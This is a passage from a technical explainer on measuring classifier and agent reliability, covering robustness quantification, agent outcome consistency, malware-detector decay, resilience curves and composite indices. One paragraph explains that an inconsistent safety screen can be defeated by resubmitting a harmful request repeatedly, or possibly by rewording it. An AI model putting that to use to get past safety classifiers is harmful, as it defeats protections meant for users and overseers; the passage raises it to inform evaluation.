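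The alteration they use is called ε-contamination. It replaces a share ε of the learned distribution with any other distribution *p*\*, which gives (1 − ε)*p* + ε*p*\*. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some choice of *p*\* makes another class at least as probable. If Δ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the two most probable classes, then

global robustness = Δ / (1 + Δ).

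The global version alters the whole joint distribution at once. A local version suits naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply the base rate of each class by a separate probability for each feature. It contaminates each of these distributions separately. With two classes, local robustness is the ε that solves

(*p*(*c*) + *t*) × (*p*(*f*₁|*c*) + *t*) × … × (*p*(*f*ₙ|*c*) + *t*) = *p*(*ĉ*, **f**), where *t* = ε/(1 − ε),

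*ĉ* is the predicted class and *c* is the other one.

Suppose a naive Bayes detector uses two features and a base rate of 10%, and it flags both of these flows as attacks.

| | Flow 1 | Flow 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability, attack | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03 | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.0003 |
| Joint probability, harmless | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018 | 0.9 × 0.002 × 0.005 = 0.000009 |
| Estimated probability of attack | 62.5% | 97.1% |
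| Global robustness | 0.012 | 0.0003 |
| Local robustness | 0.035 | 0.014 |

The detector's confidence is far higher for flow 2, but its prediction for flow 1 is more robust. Flow 2 has features that are rare in both classes, so its 97.1% confidence depends on very small estimated probabilities, and a small error in those could reverse the prediction. For flow 1, "attack" remains the more probable class as long as the true distribution differs from the learned one by a contamination of no more than 1.2%.

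An uncertainty measure, by contrast, estimates how likely a prediction is to be wrong. Detavernier and De Bock compared their two robustness measures with five uncertainty measures, including the estimated probability of error and the disagreement among ten retrained copies of the model. They generated artificial data with three classes and four features, trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 examples, and created a shift by mixing a random distribution into the training distribution, in a proportion of up to 40%. They then ranked 1,000 test predictions by each measure and calculated the accuracy of those ranked most reliable.

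As the training sets shrank and the shift grew, the uncertainty measures got worse at picking out the correct predictions. The robustness measures got considerably worse only with the smallest training sets and the largest shift. With 100 examples and no shift, the robustness measures were about as good as the uncertainty measures.

The advantage was less clear on real data. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) found no overall winner on 14 real datasets with naive Bayes classifiers, although a ranking that combined both kinds of measure was usually best or close to best. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) again used 14 datasets and scored each measure by the accuracy on the predictions left after rejecting the least reliable ones, averaged over all rejection rates. For naive Bayes, local robustness was the best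 of eight measures on six datasets. With only 50 training examples and 20% of their feature values corrupted, it was best on nine. Global robustness was not competitive in either test.

In the standard setting, counting wins overstates how well local robustness did. It beat the best uncertainty measure on six datasets, but by at most 0.7 percentage points, and it lost by 3 to 6 points on four others. In the harder setting, where data are scarce and shifted, its largest win was 3.3 points and its largest loss 4.2, so the evidence for an advantage is stronger there.

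Many detectors are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of each class directly and have no joint distribution to contaminate. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (De Bock and Lassance, 2026) proposes a measure for them. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) allows other ways of altering a generative model and reports that the resulting values still correlate with accuracy. Operators can use all these measures to decide which predictions an analyst should check.

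### Repeated runs on the same input

Some systems give different results even when neither the input nor the model changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, then

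outcome consistency = the mean of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks.

| Success rate *p* on a task | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |

Constant failure therefore counts as perfect consistency. The score differs between agents that have the same 60% success rate overall. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, and its developers can find and fix the causes of those failures. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04.

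Two runs of the same task have different outcomes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The score, (2*p* − 1)², is 1 minus twice that probability. Estimating *p* from *K* runs overstates the score by (1 − true score)/*K* on average. With five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score about 0.2 instead of 0. Estimating the probability of different outcomes directly, as the share of all pairs of runs that differ, removes this bias.

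Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

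Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of many. Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Each of the two benchmarks was run with one software framework, so a different framework could change these results. An earlier preprint misstated how outcome consistency is calculated, and the formula above follows the corrected version.

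The paper measures three other dimensions besides consistency. Robustness is the fraction of its performance that an agent keeps under each kind of change, capped at 1. Predictability is 1 minus the mean squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Safety combines how often an agent breaks rules with how serious the consequences are. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

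This pairing doesn't fully solve the problem of constant failure. An agent that always fails and always states zero confidence gets perfect scores for outcome consistency and predictability, while its retention is undefined (0/0). Its accuracy therefore has to be reported separately.

Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that a separate score is redundant because a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They reply that this holds only near perfect accuracy, which current agents have not reached on realistic tasks. The formula is consistent with this reply, because for an average success rate *a*, the score can't fall below (2*a* − 1)². It can therefore lie anywhere between 0.04 and 1 at 60% accuracy, but only between 0.96 and 1 at 99%.

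Many classifiers are in that upper range, so testers should calculate the score for these on attacks alone. A detector with 99% accuracy and 80% recall could score anywhere from 0.36 to 1 on attacks. A frozen detector that always returns the same output for the same features scores exactly 1, regardless of its quality. The score is informative when the process includes something random, such as packet sampling, a language model used as a screen, or the seeds that changed which attack campaigns were detected in Zhao and Hassan's tests.

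Inconsistency is also a security weakness in a classifier that screens user requests. If the classifier has a 90% chance of blocking a harmful request on each independent attempt, a user who submits the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Repeating a request would not help if the classifier always blocked the same 90% of harmful requests, though rewording it might.

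### When a changed prediction is right

All these scores treat a constant prediction as good, which is correct only if the true class is constant too. Packet sampling doesn't turn an attack into harmless traffic, and malware with extra bytes at the end is still malware. But changing a few words can turn a request for help recognising phishing emails into a request for help writing them, so a screen that gives both requests the same answer is wrong about one of them.

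A tester can measure the two cases separately. Suppose the test set for a screen contains 100 pairs of requests with the same meaning and 100 pairs in which a small edit changes the true class. The ideal flip rate is 0% for the first set and 100% for the second. A screen that flips on 5% of the first and 60% of the second is steady under rewording, but it gets a request wrong in at least 40 of the edited pairs. Pooling the sets would give a flip rate of 32.5%, which has no useful interpretation.

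The same limit applies to proofs of stability. Calzavara and colleagues note that the correct labels in the neighbourhood of a test input are unknown. If the true boundary between attacks and harmless flows runs through that neighbourhood, a detector that gives the same prediction throughout it must misclassify the inputs on one side.

The true class of an input can change over time without any visible change in the input, as it did for two flows in the ten-flow example. If an updated detector flagged those flows but the test set still labelled them harmless, each correct new alarm would count as a negative flip. The tester therefore needs to check the labels of inputs whose predictions changed before treating the new predictions as errors.

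## Performance over time: decay, drops and recovery

Means, ranges and worst-month figures don't depend on the order of the months. The order matters to an operator because a detector that has lost a few points every month will probably lose more, whereas one that dropped once and recovered may be fine. Scores that treat performance as a curve over time measure its average height, its slope, or the size and length of its dips. The table compares three detectors by their F1 scores over five months.

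| Detector | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Area under time | Theil–Sen slope, points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Fading | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | −7.9 |
| Dipping | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |

The average height is the same for all three. The slope picks out Fading but can't tell Dipping from Steady.

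### Area under time

Area under time (AUT) is the average height of the curve. If *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the values of a performance measure in *N* successive test periods, joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area beneath them by its width gives

AUT = Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2 / (*N* − 1), with *k* running from 1 to *N* − 1.

For Fading, the four terms are 0.925, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.675, which add up to 3.2, so the AUT is 3.2/4 = 0.80. The first and last periods count half as much as the others. Dipping's AUT is lower than its plain mean of 0.82 because its bad month falls in the middle. If the bad month had come last, the AUT would have been 0.85. This difference in weighting matters little over 24 months but a good deal over five months.

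Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, introduced AUT together with three rules for testing malware classifiers:

1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. The malware and the harmless apps in each test period come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test data matches the share in real use.

The second rule prevents a less obvious error than the other two. If the malware in a dataset is older than the harmless apps, a classifier can score well by using recently introduced system functions to tell old apps from new ones.

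The researchers applied these rules to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which about 10% were malware. They trained three classifiers on the 2014 apps and calculated F1 for each of the next 24 months. Drebin, a linear model that uses features such as an app's permissions, had an AUT of 0.58. A neural network with the same features had an AUT of 0.64. MaMaDroid, a random forest that uses the order in which an app calls system functions, had an AUT of 0.32. Cross-validation, which mixes apps from all dates, had given F1 scores of 0.91 for Drebin and 0.83 for MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 was the highest of the three, but its developers had measured it on data containing 86% malware.

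These classifiers and apps are now old. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) added two more years of apps and showed how much the length of the test matters. They trained Drebin and the neural network DeepDrebin on apps from 2014 and never retrained them.

| AUT of F1 | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second year | 0.51 | 0.55 |
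| Third year | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth year | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The neural network looked more durable in the original study, but its advantage disappears over four years because it was ahead only in the second year. The four-year figure also obscures a sharp drop in the last three months, when AUT was 0.14 for Drebin and 0.13 for DeepDrebin, down from 0.55 and 0.52 in the previous three months. Kan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating AUT over shorter windows as well. AUTs from tests of different lengths are not comparable, because a classifier that decays scores lower the longer the test runs.

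AUT also has the same faults as the measure it averages. Raising the share of malware in the training data makes a classifier more likely to flag an app. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised it from 10% to 50% for MaMaDroid, the AUT of F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but false positives over the two years rose from 274 to 4,160. The AUT of recall rose from 0.20 to 0.60, and that of precision fell from 0.77 to 0.50. An operator with too few analysts to check that many false positives might prefer the version with the lower F1.

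### The Theil–Sen slope

The Theil–Sen slope measures how fast performance changes. The tester calculates the slope between every pair of months, (*f*ⱼ − *f*ᵢ)/(*j* − *i*), and takes the median. Five months make ten pairs. Fading's ten slopes lie between −10 and −5 points a month, and their median is −7.9. For Dipping, six of the ten slopes are zero, two are negative and two are positive, so the median is zero.

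The slope uses the median, so one unusual month hardly changes it. This is useful when the month is unusual because of a small sample or a monitoring fault, but it also means that a real failure in a single month hardly affects the slope.

The slope can also miss a lasting failure. If a detector's F1 is 0.90 for nine months and 0.50 for the next three, 39 of its 66 pairs of months have a slope of zero, so the median slope is zero too. An operator who relied on the slope would still see no problem after three months at 0.50. Over a shorter record, a sudden drop can look like rapid decay. A detector that scores 0.90 for three months and 0.50 for two has a slope of −11.7 points a month, steeper than Fading's, although its performance changed only once.

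The slope also doesn't measure the level of performance, so the constant-classifier objection applies here too. Reporting AUT beside the slope fixes this, and adding the lowest monthly score shows the dip.

### Malware detectors from 2022 to 2024

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) uses Theil–Sen slopes to follow more recent detectors. Its evaluation framework, AURORA, tracks both F1 and whether a detector's confidence remains useful, since operators use confidence to decide which predictions an analyst should check.

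Their main dataset, Hypercube, contains 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, with about nine harmless apps for each malicious one. The researchers trained each detector on the 2021 apps. Every month after that, the detector classified the new apps, and the researchers then retrained it with the correct labels of 400 apps, chosen mainly because the detector was least certain about them. After six months of calibration, they reported results for the 30 months from July 2022, averaged over five random seeds. They compared sixteen confidence functions, which calculate how sure a detector is. Twelve came from ten detectors, two of which had two functions each, and four came from versions of Transcendent, which adds a separate reliability check to an existing detector.

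F1 declined in all sixteen cases and with every seed, despite monthly retraining. The slopes ranged from −0.81 points a month for the detector CADE to −1.61 for SecSVM, a detector hardened against manipulation. Average F1 was 38.3% for CADE and 26.8% for SecSVM. If both declines had been linear, both detectors would have started near 50%, and after 30 months CADE would have been at about 27% and SecSVM below 4%.

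Five of the same methods decayed much less when Herzog and colleagues ran them on three older datasets. Slopes lay between −0.55 and +0.14 on a dataset released with Transcendent and within 0.12 of zero on APIGraph. On AndroZoo, almost all were positive. With 400 labels a month, the detector HCC averaged an F1 of 84.5% on AndroZoo and 39.1% on Hypercube. The periods and training procedures differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Still, a slope describes a detector's performance on particular data, and a vendor's figure from an old dataset may not apply to current apps.

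### When confidence decays separately

A useful confidence function gives lower confidence to wrong predictions than to right ones. AURORA's main measure of this is the excess area under the risk–coverage curve (E-AURC). To calculate it:

1. Rank the predictions from most to least confident.
2. For each *k*, calculate the error rate among the *k* most confident predictions.
3. Average these error rates.
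4. Subtract the average that a perfect ranking, with every error at the bottom, would give.

For example, if a detector makes one error in five predictions and is least confident about that one, the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, and their average is 0.04. This is the best possible ranking, so the excess is zero. If the detector is most confident about its error, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Their average is 0.46, and the excess is 0.42. Confident errors therefore increase the excess the most, which is appropriate because no analyst would check them.

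Herzog and colleagues tracked the ranking over time using failure AUROC, the probability that a wrong prediction has lower confidence than a right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, as with AUC. The table gives their results for some of the detectors, with E-AURC multiplied by 100. The target in the last column was 11.7%.

| Detector (confidence function) | F1 | F1 slope | E-AURC | Failure AUROC, first and last six months | Apps sent to analysts |
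|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | −0.93 | 5.41 | 0.74, 0.62 | 10.3% |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | −1.23 | 4.53 | 0.72, 0.65 | 9.9% |
| HCC (class probability) | 39.1% | −1.04 | 5.36 | 0.64, 0.65 | 10.2% |
| HCC (pseudo-loss) | 39.1% | −1.04 | 7.12 | 0.62, 0.48 | 16.2% |
| CADE (class probability) | 38.3% | −0.81 | 7.04 | 0.54, 0.59 | 23.6% |
| CADE (distance) | 38.3% | −0.81 | 8.20 | 0.56, 0.51 | 12.7% |

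DRMD had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin ranked its errors best, as measured by E-AURC. On Hypercube and AndroZoo, the detector with the highest F1 was never the best at ranking its errors, whether the researchers supplied 50, 100, 200 or 400 labels a month. On the other two datasets, DeepDrebin or its Transcendent version led on both measures. E-AURC also depends partly on how many errors a detector makes, and Herzog and colleagues advise reading it together with F1.

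The two HCC rows come from identical predictions, so their F1 curves are the same. Confidence calculated from the class probabilities ranked errors as well at the end as at the start, but the pseudo-loss, which compares each app with similar training examples, ended slightly worse than a random ranking. The most striking case was DeepDrebin on AndroZoo with 50 labels a month. Its F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, which is worse than a random ranking. An operator who tracked only F1 would have missed this decline.

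Confidence also determines how much work analysts receive. At the start of each month, the researchers set a threshold that would have sent analysts an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. The target averaged 11.7% of arrivals. Thirteen of the sixteen functions sent too few apps, and the shortfall grew for twelve of them. CADE sent twice the target when its confidence came from class probabilities.

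The shortfalls are weaker evidence of drift than they look, because arrivals fell from about 5,600 to 1,700 a month during the test. A threshold based on six busier months will then send too few apps even if the scores haven't changed. If arrivals had fallen at a constant percentage rate, this effect alone would have reduced the average share from 11.7% to about 10%, which is close to what many of the detectors sent. The functions that sent too many apps did so despite this effect, so their scores must have shifted.

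Withholding uncertain predictions can lower F1 on the remaining ones. For nine of the sixteen confidence functions, F1 was lower on the apps the detector kept than on all apps. Withholding a correct detection lowers F1, while withholding a correct "harmless" verdict doesn't change it, so F1 can fall if a detector is least sure about the malware it catches. CADE's F1 fell from 38.3% to 2.7% with one confidence function and rose to 42.5% with the other. HCC's fell to 25.8% with class probabilities and rose to 43.2% with the pseudo-loss, although the pseudo-loss was much worse at ranking errors. These figures leave out what analysts would decide about the withheld apps, so they don't measure the performance of the whole process.

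### How retraining and repair change the scores

Retraining usually raises AUT, and the gain depends on how many new samples the operator can label. Pendlebury and colleagues measured the trade-off between labelling effort and AUT for Drebin and MaMaDroid. Each month, they labelled the apps whose classifications were least certain and added them to the training data.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | AUT, Drebin | AUT, MaMaDroid |
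|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave Drebin more than half of the gain from full labelling, and MaMaDroid more than a third. Beyond 25%, extra labels made almost no difference. The paper cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, fully labelling each month's apps would take about 37 days of work, so only labelling a small share is realistic. Reports of a retrained detector's AUT should therefore include the number of labels used.

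Another option is to quarantine uncertain apps for manual inspection. With this approach, Drebin's AUT rose to 0.717, about the same as with 709 labels, but Drebin rejected 10,283 apps, roughly one in seven. MaMaDroid rejected 3,595 apps, and its AUT fell to 0.280. These scores cover only the apps that received predictions, so a classifier could raise its score by rejecting all the difficult ones.

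Retraining doesn't guarantee stable performance. It greatly raised the mean F1 of Soukup and colleagues' network classifier, but the Hypercube detectors kept declining even with 400 new labels a month. With 50 a month, their slopes ranged from −1.55 to −1.15. The larger budget made the slowest declines slower but did not slow the fastest, although Herzog and colleagues caution that they ran the smaller budgets separately.

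Retraining also makes the slope harder to interpret. If a detector starts at 0.90 and loses three points a month, and its operator restores it to 0.90 by retraining it after six months, its scores fall from 0.90 to 0.75 twice over twelve months.

| | AUT | Theil–Sen slope, points a month | Final month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without retraining | 0.735 | −3.0 | 0.57 |
| With retraining after six months | 0.825 | −1.1 | 0.75 |

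The detector still loses three points a month between updates, and its long-term trend is flat, so the slope of −1.1 describes neither. The tester should calculate the slope separately for each interval between updates and report the level that each update restores. The operator can use the slope within an interval to decide how often to retrain, and the restored levels to check whether retraining still works. If successive updates brought the detector back to 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, retraining more often would not fix the decline in the restored level.

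### The resilience curve

Monthly scores work well for tracking slow decay, but an overload or an outage can begin and end within an hour. Engineers describe such events with a resilience curve, which plots performance before, during and after a disturbance. In its simplest form, the resilience triangle, performance drops at once and then recovers gradually. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) traces the triangle to a 2003 study of earthquakes by Michel Bruneau and colleagues. In a later version, the resilience trapezoid, performance falls gradually and stays low for a period before recovering.

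If *P*₀(*t*) is normal performance and *P*(*t*) is actual performance, the loss during a disturbance that starts at time *a* and ends at time *b* is

loss area = ∫ (*P*₀(*t*) − *P*(*t*)) d*t*, from *a* to *b*.

Heavy traffic might overload the company's intrusion detector, so that its recall falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.20 over 5 minutes, stays there for 10 minutes, and climbs steadily back to 0.95 over the next 15. The loss is 1.9 recall-minutes during the fall, 7.5 at the bottom and 5.6 during the recovery, for a total of 15. If two attacks arrive each minute, the detector misses 30 more attacks than usual. A triangle with the same depth and length has an area of only 11.25 because it has no flat stretch at the bottom.

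Other measures describe the shape of the dip.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value for the overload |
|---|---|---|
| Retained share | Area under actual performance ÷ area under normal performance | 0.47 |
| Greatest depth | Normal level − lowest level | 0.75 |
| Average depth | Normal level − average level before recovery begins | 0.63 |
| Time until recovery begins | Start of recovery − start of the fall | 15 minutes |
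| Total duration | End of recovery − start of the fall | 30 minutes |
| Recovery speed | Rise in performance ÷ time it takes | 0.05 per minute |
| Recovered level | Level afterwards ÷ level before | 1.00 |

Researchers use the same words for different measures. Strzoda and colleagues define duration as the time until recovery begins, and they use the average depth. *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) defines "robustness" as the lowest performance during the dip, which is 0.20 here. Its "recovery rate" is 1 divided by the total duration, so it measures the speed of the whole event instead of the slope of the recovery. Two vendors could therefore report durations of 15 and 30 minutes for the same event.

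Koenig and colleagues point out that area alone doesn't distinguish a deep, short dip from a shallow, long one. A detector whose recall drops by five points for 300 minutes also loses 15 recall-minutes. If attacks arrive at a constant rate, both dips cause the same number of missed attacks. But if an attacker can cause the overload and strike while recall is at its lowest, the deep dip is much worse.

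The retained share can also mislead because it divides by the length of each event, which makes a long, slight drop in performance look mild. It is 0.47 for the overload but 0.95 for the shallow dip, even though the total loss is the same.

### Where a disturbance begins and ends

All these measures require marking when the fall starts, when recovery starts and when recovery ends. Strzoda and colleagues argue that marking these points by hand makes the results depend on the analyst, so they trained four machine-learning models to do it. The models use the latest 20 measurements to label the current moment as normal, disturbed or recovering.

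They trained the models on simulated wireless networks. In each 200-second run, one to three of the four base stations or access points failed after 40 seconds and came back 20 or 40 seconds later. The simulator recorded the probability that a packet arrived. They used 365 runs for training and 92 for testing, then applied the same models, without retraining, to 270 simulated runs of an airport in bad weather, where they measured performance by the length of the aircraft queues. For each measure, the table gives the most accurate model's average percentage error compared with the values from the true stages.

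| Measure | Wireless networks | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| Loss area | 0.35% | 1.65% |
| Retained share | 0.82% | 9.56% |
| Time until recovery begins | 3.08% | 6.07% |
| Average depth | 0.90% | 10.60% |

The wireless networks failed abruptly, so the start of the disturbance was easy to find. At the airport, queues built up slowly and the models detected the disturbance too late. Missing the first few moments barely changed the loss area, because the loss was still small. But performance was still high then, so omitting those moments lowered the retained share and made the disturbance look deeper than it was.

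The overload example shows the same pattern. If the analyst marks the start two minutes late, the loss area falls by 2%, from 15 to 14.7, and the retained share falls by almost 6%, from 0.474 to 0.447. If the analyst marks the end too late and includes 30 minutes of normal operation after the recovery, the loss area stays at 15 but the retained share rises to 0.74. Loss area is therefore the safer measure when the boundaries are uncertain.

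Strzoda and colleagues used only simulations with a single disturbance and a full return to normal. Real classifiers may recover only partly, or encounter a second disturbance before recovering from the first. The models were also worse at recognising recovery in the wireless data, where the best F1 for that stage was 74%, compared with more than 98% for the other two stages. The resulting measures were still accurate for those data, but errors could be larger in a network with longer recoveries.

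Some curves have no clear stages at all. Yeligeti, Gils and Nowak (2025), in *A composite metric for evaluating system resilience with non-idealistic performance curves*, give the example of an energy network in which supply and demand vary during the repairs, so performance rises and falls several times. A detector could behave similarly if an attack came in waves. They propose four quantities that don't depend on the shape of the curve:

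- the loss area
- the lowest performance
- the time below a critical level that the analyst chooses
- whether performance has fully recovered by the end of the evaluation period.

These measures don't require the analyst to find stages, but the analyst still has to choose the evaluation period. Yeligeti and colleagues end it when the system should have recovered and divide the loss area by the period's length. For the overload, the average loss of recall is 0.50 over 30 minutes and 0.25 over an hour. A vendor could halve the reported loss by doubling the period, so the researchers require the same period for all systems that face the same event.

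Their test for full recovery is also strict. They multiply the four components into one index, which is zero if performance at the end is even slightly below its full level. For a classifier, sampling noise could decide whether the index is zero. A tester who measures recall on 200 attacks can't distinguish 0.95 from 0.94, so "recovered" should mean that performance is within a margin of its full level, fixed in advance.

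### A classifier that looked resilient because it was bad

Koenig and colleagues built RESMETRIC, a software tool that calculates many of these measures from any performance curve. It also calculates antifragility, an improvement in resilience from one disturbance to the next. Their demonstration shows how the worst classifier can score well on a measure of change over time.

The task was to identify gases in a pipeline from sensor readings. The sensors degraded over time, so the readings for the same gas shifted. The researchers compared the accuracy of four models:

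- an offline model, which its developers trained once and never updated
- an online model, updated with the previous batch of data
- a lifelong-learning model, in which a second system manages the updates
- an ensemble of decision trees within the same lifelong-learning system.

The offline model's accuracy got worse over time and was always below the chosen threshold of 80%. The other three models stayed above 80% until near the end. The offline model was clearly the worst by both average accuracy and time spent below the threshold.

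To calculate antifragility, RESMETRIC finds the dips in the curve, measures each one, for example by its lowest accuracy, and compares successive dips. The result is 0 if every dip is worse than the one before, between 0 and 1 if some are better and some worse, and 1 plus the average rate of improvement if none is worse. In the demonstration, the researchers averaged the results for lowest accuracy, recovery rate and recovered level.

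They did this with two methods of finding dips. The first treats everything between two local peaks as a dip. The second fits straight lines to sections of the curve and looks for steady periods between the dips.

| Model | Antifragility, peaks method | Antifragility, straight-line method |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Highest | Highest, at almost twice its value under the peaks method |
| Online | Between the highest and lowest | 0 |
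| Ensemble | Between the highest and lowest | 0 |
| Lifelong learning | Lowest | Impossible to calculate |

The offline model came first under both methods. Antifragility depends only on changes between dips, so a poor model can score well. If one detector's lowest accuracies in three successive dips are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.87, its antifragility on that measure is 0. A detector with 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 scores above 1, even though all three of its accuracies are far lower. This is a variant of the constant-classifier objection in which a bad classifier scores well because it has room to improve.

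The number of dips explains much of the difference between the two methods. The straight-line method found fewer dips, and it found only one for the lifelong-learning model, so there was nothing to compare it with. Two dips allow only one comparison, so each measure gives either 0 or at least 1, and a tiny change in the data can switch the result between them. A classifier so robust that it never dips has no antifragility score.

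The peaks method has the opposite problem, because it can count noise as disturbances. In a series of independent random values, about one point in three is higher than both of its neighbours. The gas curves had 136 points each, so a classifier with constant true accuracy and independent sampling errors would show about 45 peaks, with a false dip between each peak and the next. RESMETRIC can smooth the data first. Koenig and colleagues recommend the straight-line method because it handles noise better, although it took about three minutes per model in the case study.

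Before using a dip detector, a tester can run it on simulated monthly or hourly results for a classifier whose accuracy never changes, with the same sample sizes as the real data. Any dips it finds in the simulated results are false. If it finds nearly as many there as in the real results, recovery rates and antifragility calculated from the real dips mostly measure noise.

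## Combining several measurements into one index

A buyer comparing intrusion detectors may have separate figures for each one's accuracy, steadiness, recovery and resistance to manipulation. A composite index weights and combines these measurements into one number, which can be used to rank the detectors. The ranking depends partly on choices that the data can't settle. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide mainly for indices that compare countries, describes weights as value judgements, whichever method produces them.

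### Building an index

An index takes four steps:

1. Choose the components.
2. Put them on a common scale on which higher is better.
3. Give each component a weight.
4. Add or multiply the weighted components.

The choice of components can decide the result on its own, as Koenig and colleagues found when different resilience measures gave different verdicts on antifragility. For detectors A, B and C, suppose the components are mean accuracy and steadiness, measured as 1 − CV:

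index = *w* × mean accuracy + (1 − *w*) × (1 − CV).

| *w* | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 | B, C, A |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 | B, A, C |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.65 | A, B, C |

The weight *w* determines how many points of CV one point of mean accuracy offsets. At *w* = 0.5, one point offsets one point, so B scores higher than A because its 12-point advantage in CV is larger than A's 9-point advantage in accuracy. A scores higher than B when *w* is above about 0.58, and C, which is useless, scores higher than A when *w* is below about 0.27.

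The scale of each measurement can affect an index as much as its weight does. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a competition score for 11 teams in which one term was on a different scale from the rest. The term had little effect when the organisers multiplied it by a small factor, but when they used a large factor, it dominated the score and changed the teams' ranking.

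A common remedy is min–max scaling, which gives the worst product 0 and the best 1 on each component. The scores then depend on which products are compared. At *w* = 0.6, B scores 0.82 and A scores 0.60 when C is included. If the buyer removes C, B's score falls to 0.40 while A's stays at 0.60, so A now ranks above B.

Fixed endpoints avoid this problem. If guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1, the mean accuracies become 0.72 for A, 0.54 for B and 0 for C. At *w* = 0.5, A now leads B by 0.79 to 0.77. The new scale doubles the differences in accuracy, which has the same effect on the ranking as raising *w* from 0.50 to 0.67 on the old scale.

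Adding components lets a strong one offset a weak one. With equal weights, components of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, the same as two components of 0.5. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.1 and taking the square root gives 0.3, so the imbalance lowers the index. If any component is zero, the product is too. The resilience indicator in *Quantitative evaluation of consecutive resilience cycles in stock market performance* (2019) falls to zero in this way if there is no recovery.

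Multiplying eliminates C only if guessing counts as zero. With plain accuracy, C still scores √(0.50 × 1) = 0.71.

Switching between the two methods may move one entry several places even if the overall ranking barely changes. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which compares countries, found a rank correlation of 0.982 between the two methods, but Italy fell from 24th to 29th under multiplication because it had scored only 5 on one component. According to the OECD handbook, multiplying still allows a surplus in one component to offset a deficit in another. If steadiness should never make up for missed attacks, the buyer needs a separate minimum for recall.

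### How easily rankings change

Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, describe a way to measure how much a ranking depends on its weights. Its exact stability is the fraction of acceptable weightings that produce the same ranking. If *w* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the three detectors' rankings have these shares:

| Order | Share of weightings |
|---|---|
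| A, B, C | 42% |
| B, A, C | 31% |
| B, C, A | 24% |
| C, B, A | 3% |

The most common ranking puts A first, but B comes first under 55% of the weightings. Chen and Jagadish therefore propose a general version that gives partial credit to similar rankings. The user decides what counts as similar, for example by treating a change in first place as more serious than a swap at the bottom.

Real rankings vary in how much they depend on the choice of weights and benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied a leaderboard that averaged six benchmark scores for 4,576 language models. The top-ranked model changed in 38% of trials with random weights, and in 12% when the weights were kept close to equal. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same information twice. Removing one of them moved the leader to fourth place. The choice of benchmarks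 affected the ranking more than the choice of weights.

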